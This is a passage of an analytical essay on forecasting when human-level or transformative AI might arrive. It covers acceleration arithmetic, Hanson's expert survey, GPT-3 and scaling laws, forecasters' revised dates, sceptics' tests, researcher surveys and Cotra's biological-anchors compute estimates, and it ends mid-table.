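If progress is accelerating, extrapolating at a constant rate can overestimate the time remaining. Suppose the rate of progress has been doubling every ten years and continues to do so. If the decade before last produced one unit of progress, the last decade produced two, for a total of three. If those three units are 5% of the path, the whole path is 60 units long and 57 remain. The next four decades would produce 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 60 units, so the gap would close in just under forty years. At a constant rate of three units every twenty years, it would take 380.

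For an exact answer, let the rate be r × 2^(t/10), where t is the number of years from today and r is today's rate. Adding up this rate over the past twenty years gives the share already covered:

f = (10r ÷ ln 2) × (1 − ¼)

Adding it up over the next T years has to give the share that remains:

1 − f = (10r ÷ ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1)

Dividing the second equation by the first removes r, and solving for T gives

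T = 10 × log₂[1 + ¾ × (1 − f) ÷ f]

For f = 5%, the expression in brackets is 1 + ¾ × 19 = 15.25, whose base-2 logarithm is 3.93, so T is about 39 years. For f = 1%, it is 1 + ¾ × 99 = 75.25, and T is about 62 years.

| Share covered in the last 20 years | Years left at a constant rate | Years left if the rate doubles every 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 20 |
| 10% | 180 | 30 |
| 5% | 380 | 39 |
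| 1% | 1,980 | 62 |

At a constant rate, Cardie's optimistic estimate for language and Dollar's pessimistic one for robot hands give timelines at least 1,900 years apart. If the rate doubles every ten years, answers of 20% and 1% give timelines only 42 years apart, so the share matters less than the speed of doubling. For a 5% answer, the wait is 21 years if the rate doubles every five years and 68 if it doubles every twenty. If the rate instead halves every ten years, the field will cover only another 1.7% of the path and never reach human level.

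The surveys give some support for acceleration but don't measure it. In 2016, 67% of respondents said progress in their area was speeding up, and AI Impacts found a majority saying so at every level of experience. Most veterans' answers about acceleration therefore suggest that their median of 142 years is too long. Of the nine people in Hanson's survey whose views on this he recorded, four reported acceleration, three a steady pace and two a slowdown. Three of the four who reported acceleration answered in 2015 or 2016 and dated it to the previous two to five years.

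Neither survey asked how much faster progress had become, and a field that accelerates once may not keep accelerating. More recent evidence does not support assuming a steady pace. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, the public and most AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred.

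### What 372 more years of past trends would involve

Mark Xu, working from interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, challenged the 372-year figure in another way, by asking what else would happen in 372 years if past trends continued. The researchers in Hanson's survey made their 5% of progress while the computing power available to them was growing enormously. Anyone who assumes that the next 5% will take another twenty years is also assuming that this growth will continue.

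Xu's calculation combines growth in spending with the falling price of computation. If the world economy grows by 3.5% a year for 372 years, the money available for the largest training run rises by a factor of roughly 10⁵. The price of computation has historically fallen tenfold every 7.7 years. If that continues, it will fall tenfold about 48 times over the same period, so each dollar would buy 10⁴⁸ times as much computation. Together, these changes would make the largest run about 10⁵³ times bigger. Training GPT-3 took around 10²³ arithmetic operations, so the largest run at the end of the period would take about 10⁷⁶.

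No computer on Earth could do this. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and at room temperature all the sunlight that has ever reached the planet would be enough for about 10⁵⁵ erasures. Evolution produced human brains using no more energy than that. If human-level intelligence needs less computation than evolution used, any forecast in which researchers use many orders of magnitude more computation than evolution and still fall short must contain an error.

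Xu argues that researchers' percentage estimates do not rise steadily as resources grow, because most of the visible progress comes near the end. One dollar invested at 10% a year takes about 217 years to become a billion dollars, but only 24 more to become ten billion. A straight-line forecast made at one billion, a tenth of the way, would put the total wait at around 2,170 years. Brains may work similarly. Most people would rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as well under 90% of the way to human level, yet chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of evolution's timespan, and the human brain is less than ten times the size of theirs.

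The strength of the objection depends on which survey result it is applied to. For the 142-year median, the same method gives a training run of about 10⁴³ operations, which Xu calls extremely high but more arguable. For the 36-year median, it gives only about 10⁵ times GPT-3's computation, which is not absurd.

A defender of the long estimate can reply that computing power is not the bottleneck, and that researchers with unlimited computers still would not know what to run on them. Evolution shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible with modest resources, but not that people will soon find out how to build it. Hanson cannot easily make this reply, because he has argued elsewhere that better hardware drives much of the progress in algorithms. Still, the calculation shows only that the straight line cannot be right. Hardware must stop improving long before 372 years are up,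 which could slow research and make the wait long.

### Why Hanson still expects a long wait

Besides the survey, Hanson's case for a distant date relies heavily on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few big jumps. He told AI Impacts in the interview that if AGI depended on one great discovery that could come at any time, a mean wait of 200 years would still leave a 1-in-200 chance of it happening next year. If it depends on thousands of small advances, it will take roughly as long as the mean and is much less likely to come early. He argues that most innovation comes from small advances. Records of the best locomotive at each date show many modest improvements and few large ones, and citations to academic papers follow the same pattern in every field. He expects intelligence, too, to consist of many partial tools with no simple principle behind them. He therefore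 thinks general AI needs human-level ability in most subfields, and so will arrive later than the date AI Impacts used, which is when the median subfield reaches that level.

Hanson has since added an argument about population in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post from about 2024 on his blog Overcoming Bias. He assumes that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. World population will plausibly peak in about thirty years because of low fertility, and he expects the economy to shrink after that and innovation to "grind to a halt", perhaps for centuries. To estimate how much innovation will happen before it halts, he compares an economy that doubles every D years with one that halves every H years. The shrinking economy's total future output equals what the growing one produces in D × log₂(1 + H ÷ D) years. With D = 23.9 and H = 60, that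 is 43 years. Adding the thirty years before the peak gives 73 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace, and other assumptions about fertility give 58 to 92. He thinks it will be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI before the pause.

On the 5% estimate, this makes his survey result even more pessimistic. If the field advanced 5% every twenty years from 2012, it would be only about a quarter of the way to human-level AI when the 73 years ended in 2097, and progress would then nearly stop. But his premise is also inconsistent with a constant rate. If innovation is proportional to an economy that doubles every 24 years, the rate of progress should double every 24 years too. The 5% case then takes about 77 years from 2012 instead of 380, so human-level AI would arrive around 2089, just before the pause.

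Hanson's own median is also earlier than his method implies. Even the top of his 5–10% range gives 2192 when counted from 2012, but Hanson told Return roughly 2150, which corresponds to a share of nearly 13%. He does not seem to have published a newer date. In 2026, commenters on Overcoming Bias asked whether he had changed his mind, because his recent posts seemed to treat advanced AI as nearer. One reply, apparently his, was "I said nothing about timescales here."

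### Whether "5% of the way" has a stable meaning

Hanson could defend the constant rate by saying that a researcher's percentage tracks doublings of resources or ability, which have come at a fairly steady pace. Someone else could say it tracks the number of problems solved, which would rise faster as the economy grows. Neither survey specified which measure to use. The investor with a billion dollars is correctly described as 10% of the way to ten billion if she counts dollars and 90% of the way if she counts factors of ten. At a constant rate, 20 years of work would leave 180 more years if it had covered 10% of the path, or about two if it had covered 90%.

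The end of the path is just as unclear. Faltings judged that constraint satisfaction had passed human level two decades earlier. Francesca Rossi, an expert in the closely related area of constraint reasoning, told Hanson that that area had come 10% of the way in twenty years and was slowing down. They may well have agreed about what the programs could do. Computers can handle far more rules than people can, but people are much better at noticing which rules matter in an untidy situation, and "human level" could refer to either ability. Peter Norvig, then at Google, was asked about language and search. He said that search engines far surpassed people at finding relevant pages but that answering deeper questions still had far to go, which AI Impacts could not convert into a percentage.

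People can also redefine a field around its successes. Hanson asked his experts to judge each field as researchers had conceived of it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out areas where progress happened to be fast. The 2016 survey let respondents name their own area, and many chose deep learning, which had become prominent only a few years before. AI Impacts introduced a bias in the other direction by leaving out areas at or above 100%, though this affected only four answers.

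A measure of distance should at least give consistent readings when people use it twice. If a researcher said in 2012 that her field had covered 5% of the path in twenty years, and in 2022 that it had covered another 15% in ten, the method would have given her a wait of 380 years the first time and about 53 the second. Neither survey asked the same people again using the same definition of the field and of human level, which would have shown whether they had seen real acceleration or had just changed their idea of how long the path was.

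## How GPT-3 changed expectations between 2020 and 2022

Many of the people who came to expect faster progress in 2020 pointed to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in May of that year. A language model is a program that takes a passage and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. During training, its developers adjust the numbers inside it, called parameters, so that the fragment that came next in the training text gets a higher probability. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion fragments, mostly from web pages, and kept nearly the same design as GPT-2.

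### Learning from examples in the prompt

Until then, developers usually adapted a language model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown's team instead put a few examples in the prompt, the text that the model continues. To get a translation, a user could write several English sentences, each followed by its French version, and then one more English sentence for GPT-3 to translate. The model's parameters stay fixed, so the examples have no effect beyond that prompt. The team calls this in-context learning. A "zero-shot" test gives no examples, a "one-shot" test gives one, and a "few-shot" test gives as many as will fit, typically 10 to 100.

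On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The best fine-tuned model, which could also search 21 million documents, scored 68.0%. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4% against a previous best of 68.0%. Other researchers had recently argued against making models larger because doubling a model's size had raised its LAMBADA score by only 1.5%.

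GPT-3's arithmetic results show how suddenly an ability could appear as models grew. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of three-digit ones, while a smaller version with 13 billion parameters solved only about half of the two-digit problems and under 10% of everything harder. Memorization explains little of this, since OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. But GPT-3's accuracy fell to about 25% with four digits and 10% with five, so it had not learned the general method of addition that children learn in school.

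It also did badly on some tests that people find easy. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it was right 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests, it averaged 71.8, while the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0.

### Why the curve mattered more than any single ability

Four months before GPT-3, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) studied how prediction improves as models grow. It measured prediction error by the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment of text that came next. A model that always gives the right fragment a 10% chance has a loss of 2.30, and one that always gives it a 20% chance has a loss of 1.61.

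The loss fell along a remarkably regular curve. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data, it was

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

Doubling a model's size N therefore multiplies its loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, whatever its starting size. Training compute follows a similar law with an exponent of 0.050, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11% if developers allocate it well. Some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, and the detailed shape of the network had little effect on the loss.

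A test score shows what one model can do. With the scaling laws, forecasters could also estimate how much better the next model would predict text, and roughly what the improvement would cost, before anyone had built it. The laws could easily have failed at larger sizes, but when Brown's team extended the compute trend by two more orders of magnitude with GPT-3, they found at most a slight departure from it.

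A forecaster could predict the next model's loss quite precisely and still have little idea what it would be able to do, because nobody knew what loss would correspond to AGI, or to any particular skill. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide sudden changes in ability, and GPT-3's arithmetic results fit that warning. By their formula, going from 13 to 175 billion parameters lowers the loss by only about 18%, yet accuracy on three-digit addition rose from under 10% to 80%.

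Kaplan's team also expected the laws to break down. Their recipe for efficient training added data much more slowly than compute, so models would eventually have too little data to improve as fast as the compute law predicted. They estimated that this would happen at around 10¹² parameters and 10⁴ petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations), give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3 came within a factor of six of that parameter count and a factor of three of that compute. In the summer of 2020, a well-informed reader could reasonably have thought that the curve was about to flatten. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that efficient training needs far more data than Kaplan's team had believed, and developers soon abandoned the recipe behind the predicted breakdown.

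### The scaling hypothesis

The independent writer Gwern Branwen used these results to defend an old and unpopular idea about how to reach AGI. Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, argues at length and with many digressions, but the main argument has four premises:

1. A program that predicted human writing as well as people can would have to understand what the writing is about.
2. A large enough network, trained on varied enough text, will acquire that understanding because shortcuts stop paying off.
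3. Prediction keeps improving as networks grow, with no sign yet of levelling off.
4. Much larger networks are affordable.

If all four are true, developers may be able to reach AGI by training bigger versions of designs they already have.

The argument for the first premise is that the easy improvements come first. A model that has learned nothing needs 8 bits of information to identify each character of a text. Learning how common each letter is reduces this to about 5 bits, learning to spell to 3 or 4, and learning to write grammatical sentences to about 2. People need roughly 0.7. Near the end, large gains in understanding bring tiny gains in prediction. A model that always calls Janelle "she" correctly, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", saves less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering that someone in the text died ten sentences ago saves even less. Gwern concludes that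 a model must learn most of what people call intelligence to save the last fraction of a bit.

For the second premise, Gwern compares memorising the answers to sums with learning the general rule for addition. A network could probably memorise tens of thousands of answers in the space it needs to represent the rule, so memorising is the better solution for a small amount of text. For an internet's worth of text, the list of answers would take up far more space than the rule. GPT-3's arithmetic is at least consistent with this.

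Gwern had not expected the third premise to still hold with GPT-3. Results from other large models had suggested that the curve was starting to bend, and that further scaling might be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters. In the essay, Gwern estimates that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and that a thousand times more compute would cut it by a further 30% or so. But the 3.3 was calculated with base-2 logarithms and the 1.73 with natural logarithms. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 lowered it by about a quarter. Correcting this helps the argument, because the projected next improvement is then about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which had just impressed people.

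Gwern estimates that training GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million and used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. A model 100 or even 1,000 times larger would be expensive for a university but cheap for a government or a big technology company.

GPT-3 was good evidence for the third premise and some evidence for the second, but it could not show that the curve would continue to human-level prediction. Gwern, who had been highly sceptical of scaling in 2004 and now admitted having been wrong, still listed ways scaling could fail. Learning the subtle lessons might take more text than exists, or a network might use its whole capacity to memorise facts. Gwern also wrote that nobody had predicted in numbers which abilities would emerge at GPT-3's size, and that nobody knew what a larger model would learn.

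The scaling hypothesis affects which dates for AGI are plausible, but it doesn't give a specific one. Gwern contrasts it with a weaker version, attributed to DeepMind, in which scale is necessary but researchers must still invent the right algorithm for each of the brain's main functions. On that view, Gwern expected the work to take another decade or two if all went well. If the strong version is right, closing the remaining gap mostly requires money and hardware.

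Some people tried to estimate a date for AGI from model size alone. In July, the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2020) published a reader's email noting that parameters had grown about tenfold from GPT to GPT-2 and a hundredfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, all within two years. This was roughly a tenfold increase every seven and a half months. At that rate, the largest models would have been more than ten thousand times GPT-3's size by the end of 2022, but none came close. The relation between size and loss was far more dependable than the rate at which developers increased size.

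### Forecasters who moved their dates

Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher interested in robot control, recorded an AGI forecast in 2015, so his change of mind is unusually easy to measure. *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at 95% or more of economically valuable work, and compares his old and new dates.

| Chance that AGI has arrived | Irpan's date in 2015 | Irpan's date in 2020 |
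|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 |

Between 2015 and 2020, he raised his estimate of the chance that AGI would arrive by 2045 from 10% to 50%, even though his median moved by only five years.

Irpan revised his dates partly for a reason separate from faster progress: he decided that his old range was too narrow, because research had surprised him more often than he expected, in both directions. He also found it absurd that he had allowed five years between the 10% and 50% dates but twenty between 50% and 90%. Widening the early part of the range makes the 10% date earlier even if nothing else changes.

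His other reasons concern the rate of progress. He had judged the difficulty of AGI by the tools of 2015 and forgotten that tools improve and that the improvements multiply. Ten gains of 26% make a system ten times better (1.26¹⁰ ≈ 10) without any single breakthrough. He had also expected a shortage of labelled data. From two conflicting studies of scaling, he worked out that a model ten times larger needs between 4 and 50 times as much data. If people had to label all of it, progress would soon stall, but GPT-3 learned from unlabelled web text. He also now credited computing power with 65% of progress toward AGI and better algorithms with 35%, whereas he had previously split the credit evenly. Because customers worldwide pay for faster chips, he expected hardware to improve more reliably than the supply of ideas.

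GPT-3 played a smaller part in Irpan's change of forecast than the timing suggests. He had already changed it before people began experimenting with GPT-3, but says the model prompted him to explain why. He did not think GPT-3 alone justified a radical change. He also admits that the exact years came from "a gut feeling", so his reasons are more informative than his dates.

That August, users of LessWrong, a web forum about AI and reasoning, began posting probability distributions for when human-level AGI would arrive. By 1 September, the vote-weighted combination of these distributions had a median of 20 June 2047. It put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 30%, and the chance of AGI arriving after 2100 or never at about 20%.

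The distributions behind that date differed widely. One participant broke the strong scaling view into three steps, giving a ¾ chance that bigger models would reach human-level language, ⅔ that developers could then add vision, and ½ that they could then add action. Together these gave a ¼ chance that all three steps would succeed, in which case AGI would probably come around 2029. Otherwise, the participant assumed that AGI would need fundamental breakthroughs, and spread most of the remaining ¾ evenly over the rest of the century. Another participant, who worked on very large language models, thought that ordinary computers could provide perhaps two more orders of magnitude of capability and would never reach AGI.

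A third participant relied mainly on the age of the field. By 2020, 64 years had passed since a founding conference in 1956. One rule of thumb gives a project that has lasted 64 years an even chance of lasting another 64, which puts the median at 2084. GPT-3 has no effect on that calculation. For this participant and perhaps others, the forecast depended more on the choice of method than on anything in Brown's paper.

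The thread recorded opinion in the months after GPT-3, but there was no similar thread from before, so it cannot show how far participants' views had moved. Individual comments elsewhere on the forum suggest that reactions varied. One user had put a 50% chance on AGI within 40 years and shortened that to 10 years. Another felt a surge of alarm, then decided that GPT-3 was roughly what they should have expected, and that any change in their forecast would only correct a mistake they had made about GPT-2 in 2019.

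### Why some people learned little from GPT-3

Within days of GPT-3's announcement, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic GPT-2 user, called it "just a bigger GPT-2". nostalgebraist considered GPT-2 the advance because it first showed people what larger models could do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was more impressed by GPT-3, replied that GPT-2's developers had predicted that scaling would bring more general abilities and had now confirmed it. The two agreed about what had happened, and nostalgebraist later accepted Kokotajlo's description.

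How much a confirmed prediction should change a forecast depends on how strongly the forecaster expected it. Suppose she gives a 20% chance to the claim that scaling alone leads to AGI, and is sure that if so, GPT-3 will stay on the curve. If she thinks it has a 90% chance of staying on the curve even if the claim is false, its success raises her 20% to

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 22%

If she had put that chance at only 30%, the same success would raise her estimate to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 45%. So someone who had fully absorbed GPT-2 and the scaling laws could reasonably have changed their estimate very little after GPT-3, while someone who had expected the curve to level off should have raised theirs substantially.

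Another commenter suspected that nostalgebraist was claiming only in hindsight to have expected GPT-3's results, and asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted for a model with 175 billion parameters. Nostalgebraist answered that performance on language tasks would improve steadily but remain well behind that of fine-tuned models. This fairly describes most of GPT-3's scores, but not those on LAMBADA or TriviaQA.

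The technical objections in nostalgebraist's post hold up better than its lack of excitement. The arithmetic tests used 50 worked examples per prompt, but anyone who can add needs only one or two to see that the task is addition. The examples may have prompted GPT-3 to use a skill it already had, in which case "learning" overstates what happened. On many individual tests, the few-shot scores had also nearly stopped rising by 175 billion parameters and were still well below fine-tuned ones. A forecaster who looked only at the average across all the tests, which was still rising slowly, would have missed these plateaus.

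Hanson, who gave his median of roughly 2150 while GPT-3 was still news, did not move to an early date either.

### The tests that sceptics ran

In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review in August 2020, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis of New York University asked whether GPT-3 was an important step toward AGI and answered, "We doubt it." They gave GPT-3 the beginnings of short everyday stories to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In its continuations of two others, a host saws a door in half to get a table into the next room, and a lawyer with stained trousers goes to court in a bathing suit.

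Marcus and Davis attributed these failures to how GPT-3 learns. They argued that it picks up correlations between words without forming a picture of the world the words describe, so it cannot work out that mixing two harmless drinks makes a harmless drink. Marcus had reported the same kinds of failure in GPT-2. Because the failures persisted after about a hundredfold increase in scale, he and Davis concluded that more scale would produce more fluent text but not "trustworthy intelligence".

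They also anticipated the reply that a better prompt gets a better answer. When they presented the juice story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly said the mixture was safe. They responded that users cannot know in advance which wording will work. This objection is decisive for anyone who wants to rely on the answers, but it is much weaker as a claim about what GPT-3 had learned, because a system with no relevant knowledge should not do better when someone asks more clearly.

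The evidence was thin, partly because OpenAI did not give them access to the model. A colleague ran a small number of prompts for them, and the article shows chosen failures without a success rate. Some of the prompts were also ambiguous. A program trained to continue text may continue a story about someone who cannot smell the drink as a murder mystery, in which death is a plausible next event. To find out whether scale was fixing the problem, they would have needed to give the same large set of questions to models of several sizes, as Brown's team did with arithmetic.

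LeCun had long compared intelligence to a cake made mostly of unsupervised learning, which needs no labels, with other methods as the icing and the cherry. GPT-3 was a success for unsupervised learning, and Gwern borrowed the image to say that the cake was finally rising. LeCun disagreed. In October 2020, he wrote that GPT-3's knowledge of the world was shallow because it came only from the statistics of text. He compared scaling up language models to create intelligent machines to building high-altitude aeroplanes to reach the moon. His comparison implies that language models could keep improving steadily without ever leading to intelligent machines, and no amount of improvement could refute that until people agreed on what counts as an intelligent machine.

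### What large surveys recorded

Bloggers and forum users often post because they have changed their minds, so surveys of machine learning researchers are a better guide to the field as a whole. Four such surveys span the period from before GPT-3 to after ChatGPT, the free chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022.

| Survey | When researchers answered | Combined 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
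| AI Impacts, first round | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Late 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| AI Impacts, second round | Summer 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, third round | October 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

GPT-3 came out between the second and third rows, and the date did not move. It moved by one year from 2016 to 2022, then by 13 years in little more than a year that included the release of ChatGPT.

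Researchers' expectations may have changed before 2022 even though the survey dates were stable. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical paid worker, whereas AI Impacts asked about every task. The 2019 target was easier, so if researchers gave the same date for the harder one in 2022, they had probably become somewhat more optimistic. Zhang's team also asked some of the 2016 respondents the original question again, and their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for this change to be statistically significant, but it is the only part of the record that follows the same people over time, and the change was in the opposite direction from Irpan's.

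The researchers' other forecast, for full automation of labor, moved from the late 2130s in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, two years after GPT-3, and then back to 2116 in 2023. Answers to this question are probably so scattered that the combined date can shift by decades without a real change in opinion. That is a more likely explanation for the later date in 2022 than GPT-3 convincing researchers that automation was further away. The 13-year shift in the HLMI date is more trustworthy because it comes from a large survey and the wording stayed the same, but it has some of the same problem.

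Differences between the samples might explain some of the 13-year shift. AI Impacts invited authors from two leading conferences in 2016 and 2022, and from six conferences and journals in 2023. But authors from the added venues would have to hold very different views from the rest to account for most of the shift.

A more convincing explanation is that few researchers had used GPT-3 much. OpenAI gave access to a limited group at first, and Gwern complained in 2020 that standard test scores gave no feel for what the model could do. In a May 2022 follow-up, Gwern wrote that the difference between the best AI and the average AI was the largest in a long time. People who knew AI mainly through Amazon's Alexa had little reason to revise their forecasts. ChatGPT removed that difference within weeks, for researchers outside language modelling as well as the public.

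Along with the publicity, the technology changed. OpenAI released GPT-4, a far more capable model, in March 2023, seven months before the survey. Researchers may have changed their forecasts because they belatedly noticed the trend that Kaplan and colleagues had described, or because they had new and stronger evidence that it was continuing. The surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nobody asked researchers about their timelines between November 2022 and March 2023.

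## Estimating the gap in computing power

By the summer of 2020, researchers could predict how much better a language model would get at predicting text if they trained it with more computing power, but nobody knew how much would be enough for AGI. Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate it. The human brain is the one proven case of general intelligence, so she estimated how much computation had gone into producing it and used the result as a guide to what training a comparable AI might take. She posted her report, usually known as "biological anchors" or "Bio Anchors", that September. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her estimates were "very much in flux", but many people in AI safety came to rely on them.

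Cotra's target is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with her, quantifies this as economic growth about ten times faster. To make the question manageable, she assumed that one trained model, running in many copies, would have this effect. She then estimated how much computation it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms, and when a developer could afford it.

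### What the brain suggests

Cotra's lowest estimate counts the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives two reasons she found the raw figure far too low. Engineers rarely match nature's efficiency, and the figure implied that AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft, had used enough computation to have a substantial chance of being transformative.

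Her highest estimate treats evolution as one training run and counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. She assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as fast as a nematode worm. This gives a total of roughly 10⁴¹ operations, or about 5,000 operations per second for each worm if neurons have existed for 600 million years.

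Between these extremes are three "neural network" anchors, to which Cotra gave 65% of the weight. They start from how fast the brain computes:

training compute = operations per second × number of training examples × seconds per example

Each second here is a "subjective" second, the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second (about three or four words of text). The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), quotes Cotra's central figures as about 10¹⁶ operations per second and 10¹³ training examples for a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ = 10²⁹ operations.

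The length of an example, which Cotra called the effective horizon, is how much experience a model needs before its developers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. For a true-or-false question about a sentence, that is the time it takes to read the sentence. For a skill such as running a company, it could be years. Cotra considered this her largest source of uncertainty and allowed anything from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Her medians are up to about thirty times higher than the simple product above because she used a range of values for each factor.

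The genome anchor also starts from the brain's speed, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. It assumes that training works somewhat like evolution, with each example lasting years.

| Anchor | Median operations | Weight | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, short horizon (up to 17 minutes) | 10³² | 15–20% | 8.5 |
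| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 9.5 |
| Neural network, medium horizon (up to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 11 |
| Neural network, long horizon (up to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 15–20% | 13.5 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 17.5 |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all of these figures are much too low.

### How a requirement becomes a date

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. If AGI requires 10³⁰, the gap is log₁₀(10³⁰ ÷ (3 × 10²³)), or about 6.5 orders of magnitude, and it rises to about 17.5 if AGI requires 10⁴¹. How long it takes to close the gap depends on how fast effective compute grows.

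| Rate of progress | Wait for 10³⁰ | Wait for 10⁴¹ |
|---|---|---|
| One order of magnitude a year | 6.5 years | 17.5 years |
| Only hardware prices improve, halving every 2.5 years | 54 years | 146 years |

At the slower rate, an order of magnitude takes 2.5 × log₂10 ≈ 8.3 years. Raising the requirement by a factor of a hundred billion, from 10³⁰ to 10⁴¹, makes the wait less than three times as long, but switching to the slower rate makes it more than eight times as long. People who understandably find Cotra's anchors bizarre often overlook how much more the rate matters.

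Cotra's own rate combined three trends. She expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years up to a ceiling of 1% of the richest country's GDP. Together, these trends add about 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.39 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, covering the 11 orders of magnitude to the medium-horizon anchor takes 28 years, or until 2048 counting from 2020. This calculation ignores the rapid early rise in spending, which would make the date earlier, and the limits on spending and price declines, which would make it later.

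The full model gave a 10% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model was too optimistic about the next few years, when a shortage of data or slow testing could hold developers back even if they had the compute. She also thought it was too pessimistic about the distant future, because someone would probably have found a different route by then.

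### Why Cotra moved her median to 2040

In 2020, Cotra estimated about a 15% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) raised this to 35% and moved her median arrival date from about 2050 to about 2040. The odds of arrival by 2036 roughly tripled, from 0.15 ÷ 0.85 to 0.35 ÷ 0.65.

Her main reason was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough. She had previously imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research itself, since the resulting AI developers could build the AI scientists. If human researchers would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, and AI developers made the field ten times faster, the work would take one year.

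The lower bar also made short horizons more plausible. Programmers can often test code within seconds, and an AI that speeds up AI research may not need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. Cotra therefore added an anchor for simply scaling up a language model to roughly the size of the brain, with a horizon of about one second. Her short-horizon anchor had assumed an average of about 32 seconds, so the new anchor cuts the requirement by 1.5 orders of magnitude.

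She also found that she had underestimated by almost a factor of ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. At 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, that error amounts to about two and a half years. The continued success of deep learning mattered less, because she had already given an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would work.

Cotra's method can give strange results. In 2022, DeepMind found that efficient training needs more data than researchers had believed. Cotra's approach fixes the model's size based on the brain, so more data per parameter means more computation and a later date. Someone who started from a target level of prediction error would have moved their date earlier, because the finding meant that reaching that error took less computation. It is hard to see why discovering a more efficient way to train models should delay AGI, and some readers of her update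 raised this objection.

Cotra openly described the social pressures on her estimates. In the two years after the report, people constantly told her that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although most economists and machine learning researchers would probably have said they were too short. She also suspected that she was changing her mind too slowly because she wanted to protect her earlier work.

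### The same sum with current figures

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as having the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 1,700 times GPT-3's total. Epoch estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold (0.7 orders of magnitude) a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

But the anchors give requirements for the algorithms of 2020, and an operation now achieves more than it did then. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that put the gain at about three- to fourfold a year. Threefold a year for five years is a gain of 3⁵ = 243 times, which would make Grok 4's training equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations with 2020 algorithms. With compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, the combined growth would be 15-fold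 a year, or almost 1.2 orders of magnitude.

| Requirement | Gap in raw compute | Wait at fivefold a year | Gap counting better algorithms | Wait at 15-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
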